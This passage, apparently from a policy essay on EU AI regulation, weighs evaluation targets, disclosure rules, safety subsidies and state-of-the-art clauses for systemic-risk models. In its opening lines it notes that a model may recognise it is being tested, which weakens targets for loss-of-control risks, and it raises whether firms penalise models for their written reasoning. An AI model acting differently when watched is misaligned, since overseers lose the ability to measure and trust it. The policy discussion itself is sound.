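Targets fit the approach Meyers and colleagues recommend. Targets are the best option for addressing misuse, including misuse of open models, but they are much less reliable for loss of control, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

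Disclosure is the least burdensome option. Anthropic has called for transparency frameworks that hold companies accountable for documenting how they manage risks, although it also supports the Code. Disclosure alone is weak protection if customers can't judge the information or don't bear the harm. It is more useful when it covers facts that testing the finished model can't establish, such as whether the company penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Every provider of a systemic-risk model should have to publish whether it did this.

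Governments could also subsidize AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that subsidies increase both safety investment and profits. Giving public money to the largest companies would be hard to defend, but funding shared tools that smaller companies could use would be easier.

A state-of-the-art clause is most defensible when a model has performed badly and its provider ignored a public, affordable and well-tested method that would have helped. In that case, the provider could have known what to do, and the AI Office would not have to rely on an unproven technique. The clause is a poor way to push the whole industry towards a promising method that only one or two companies have tried.
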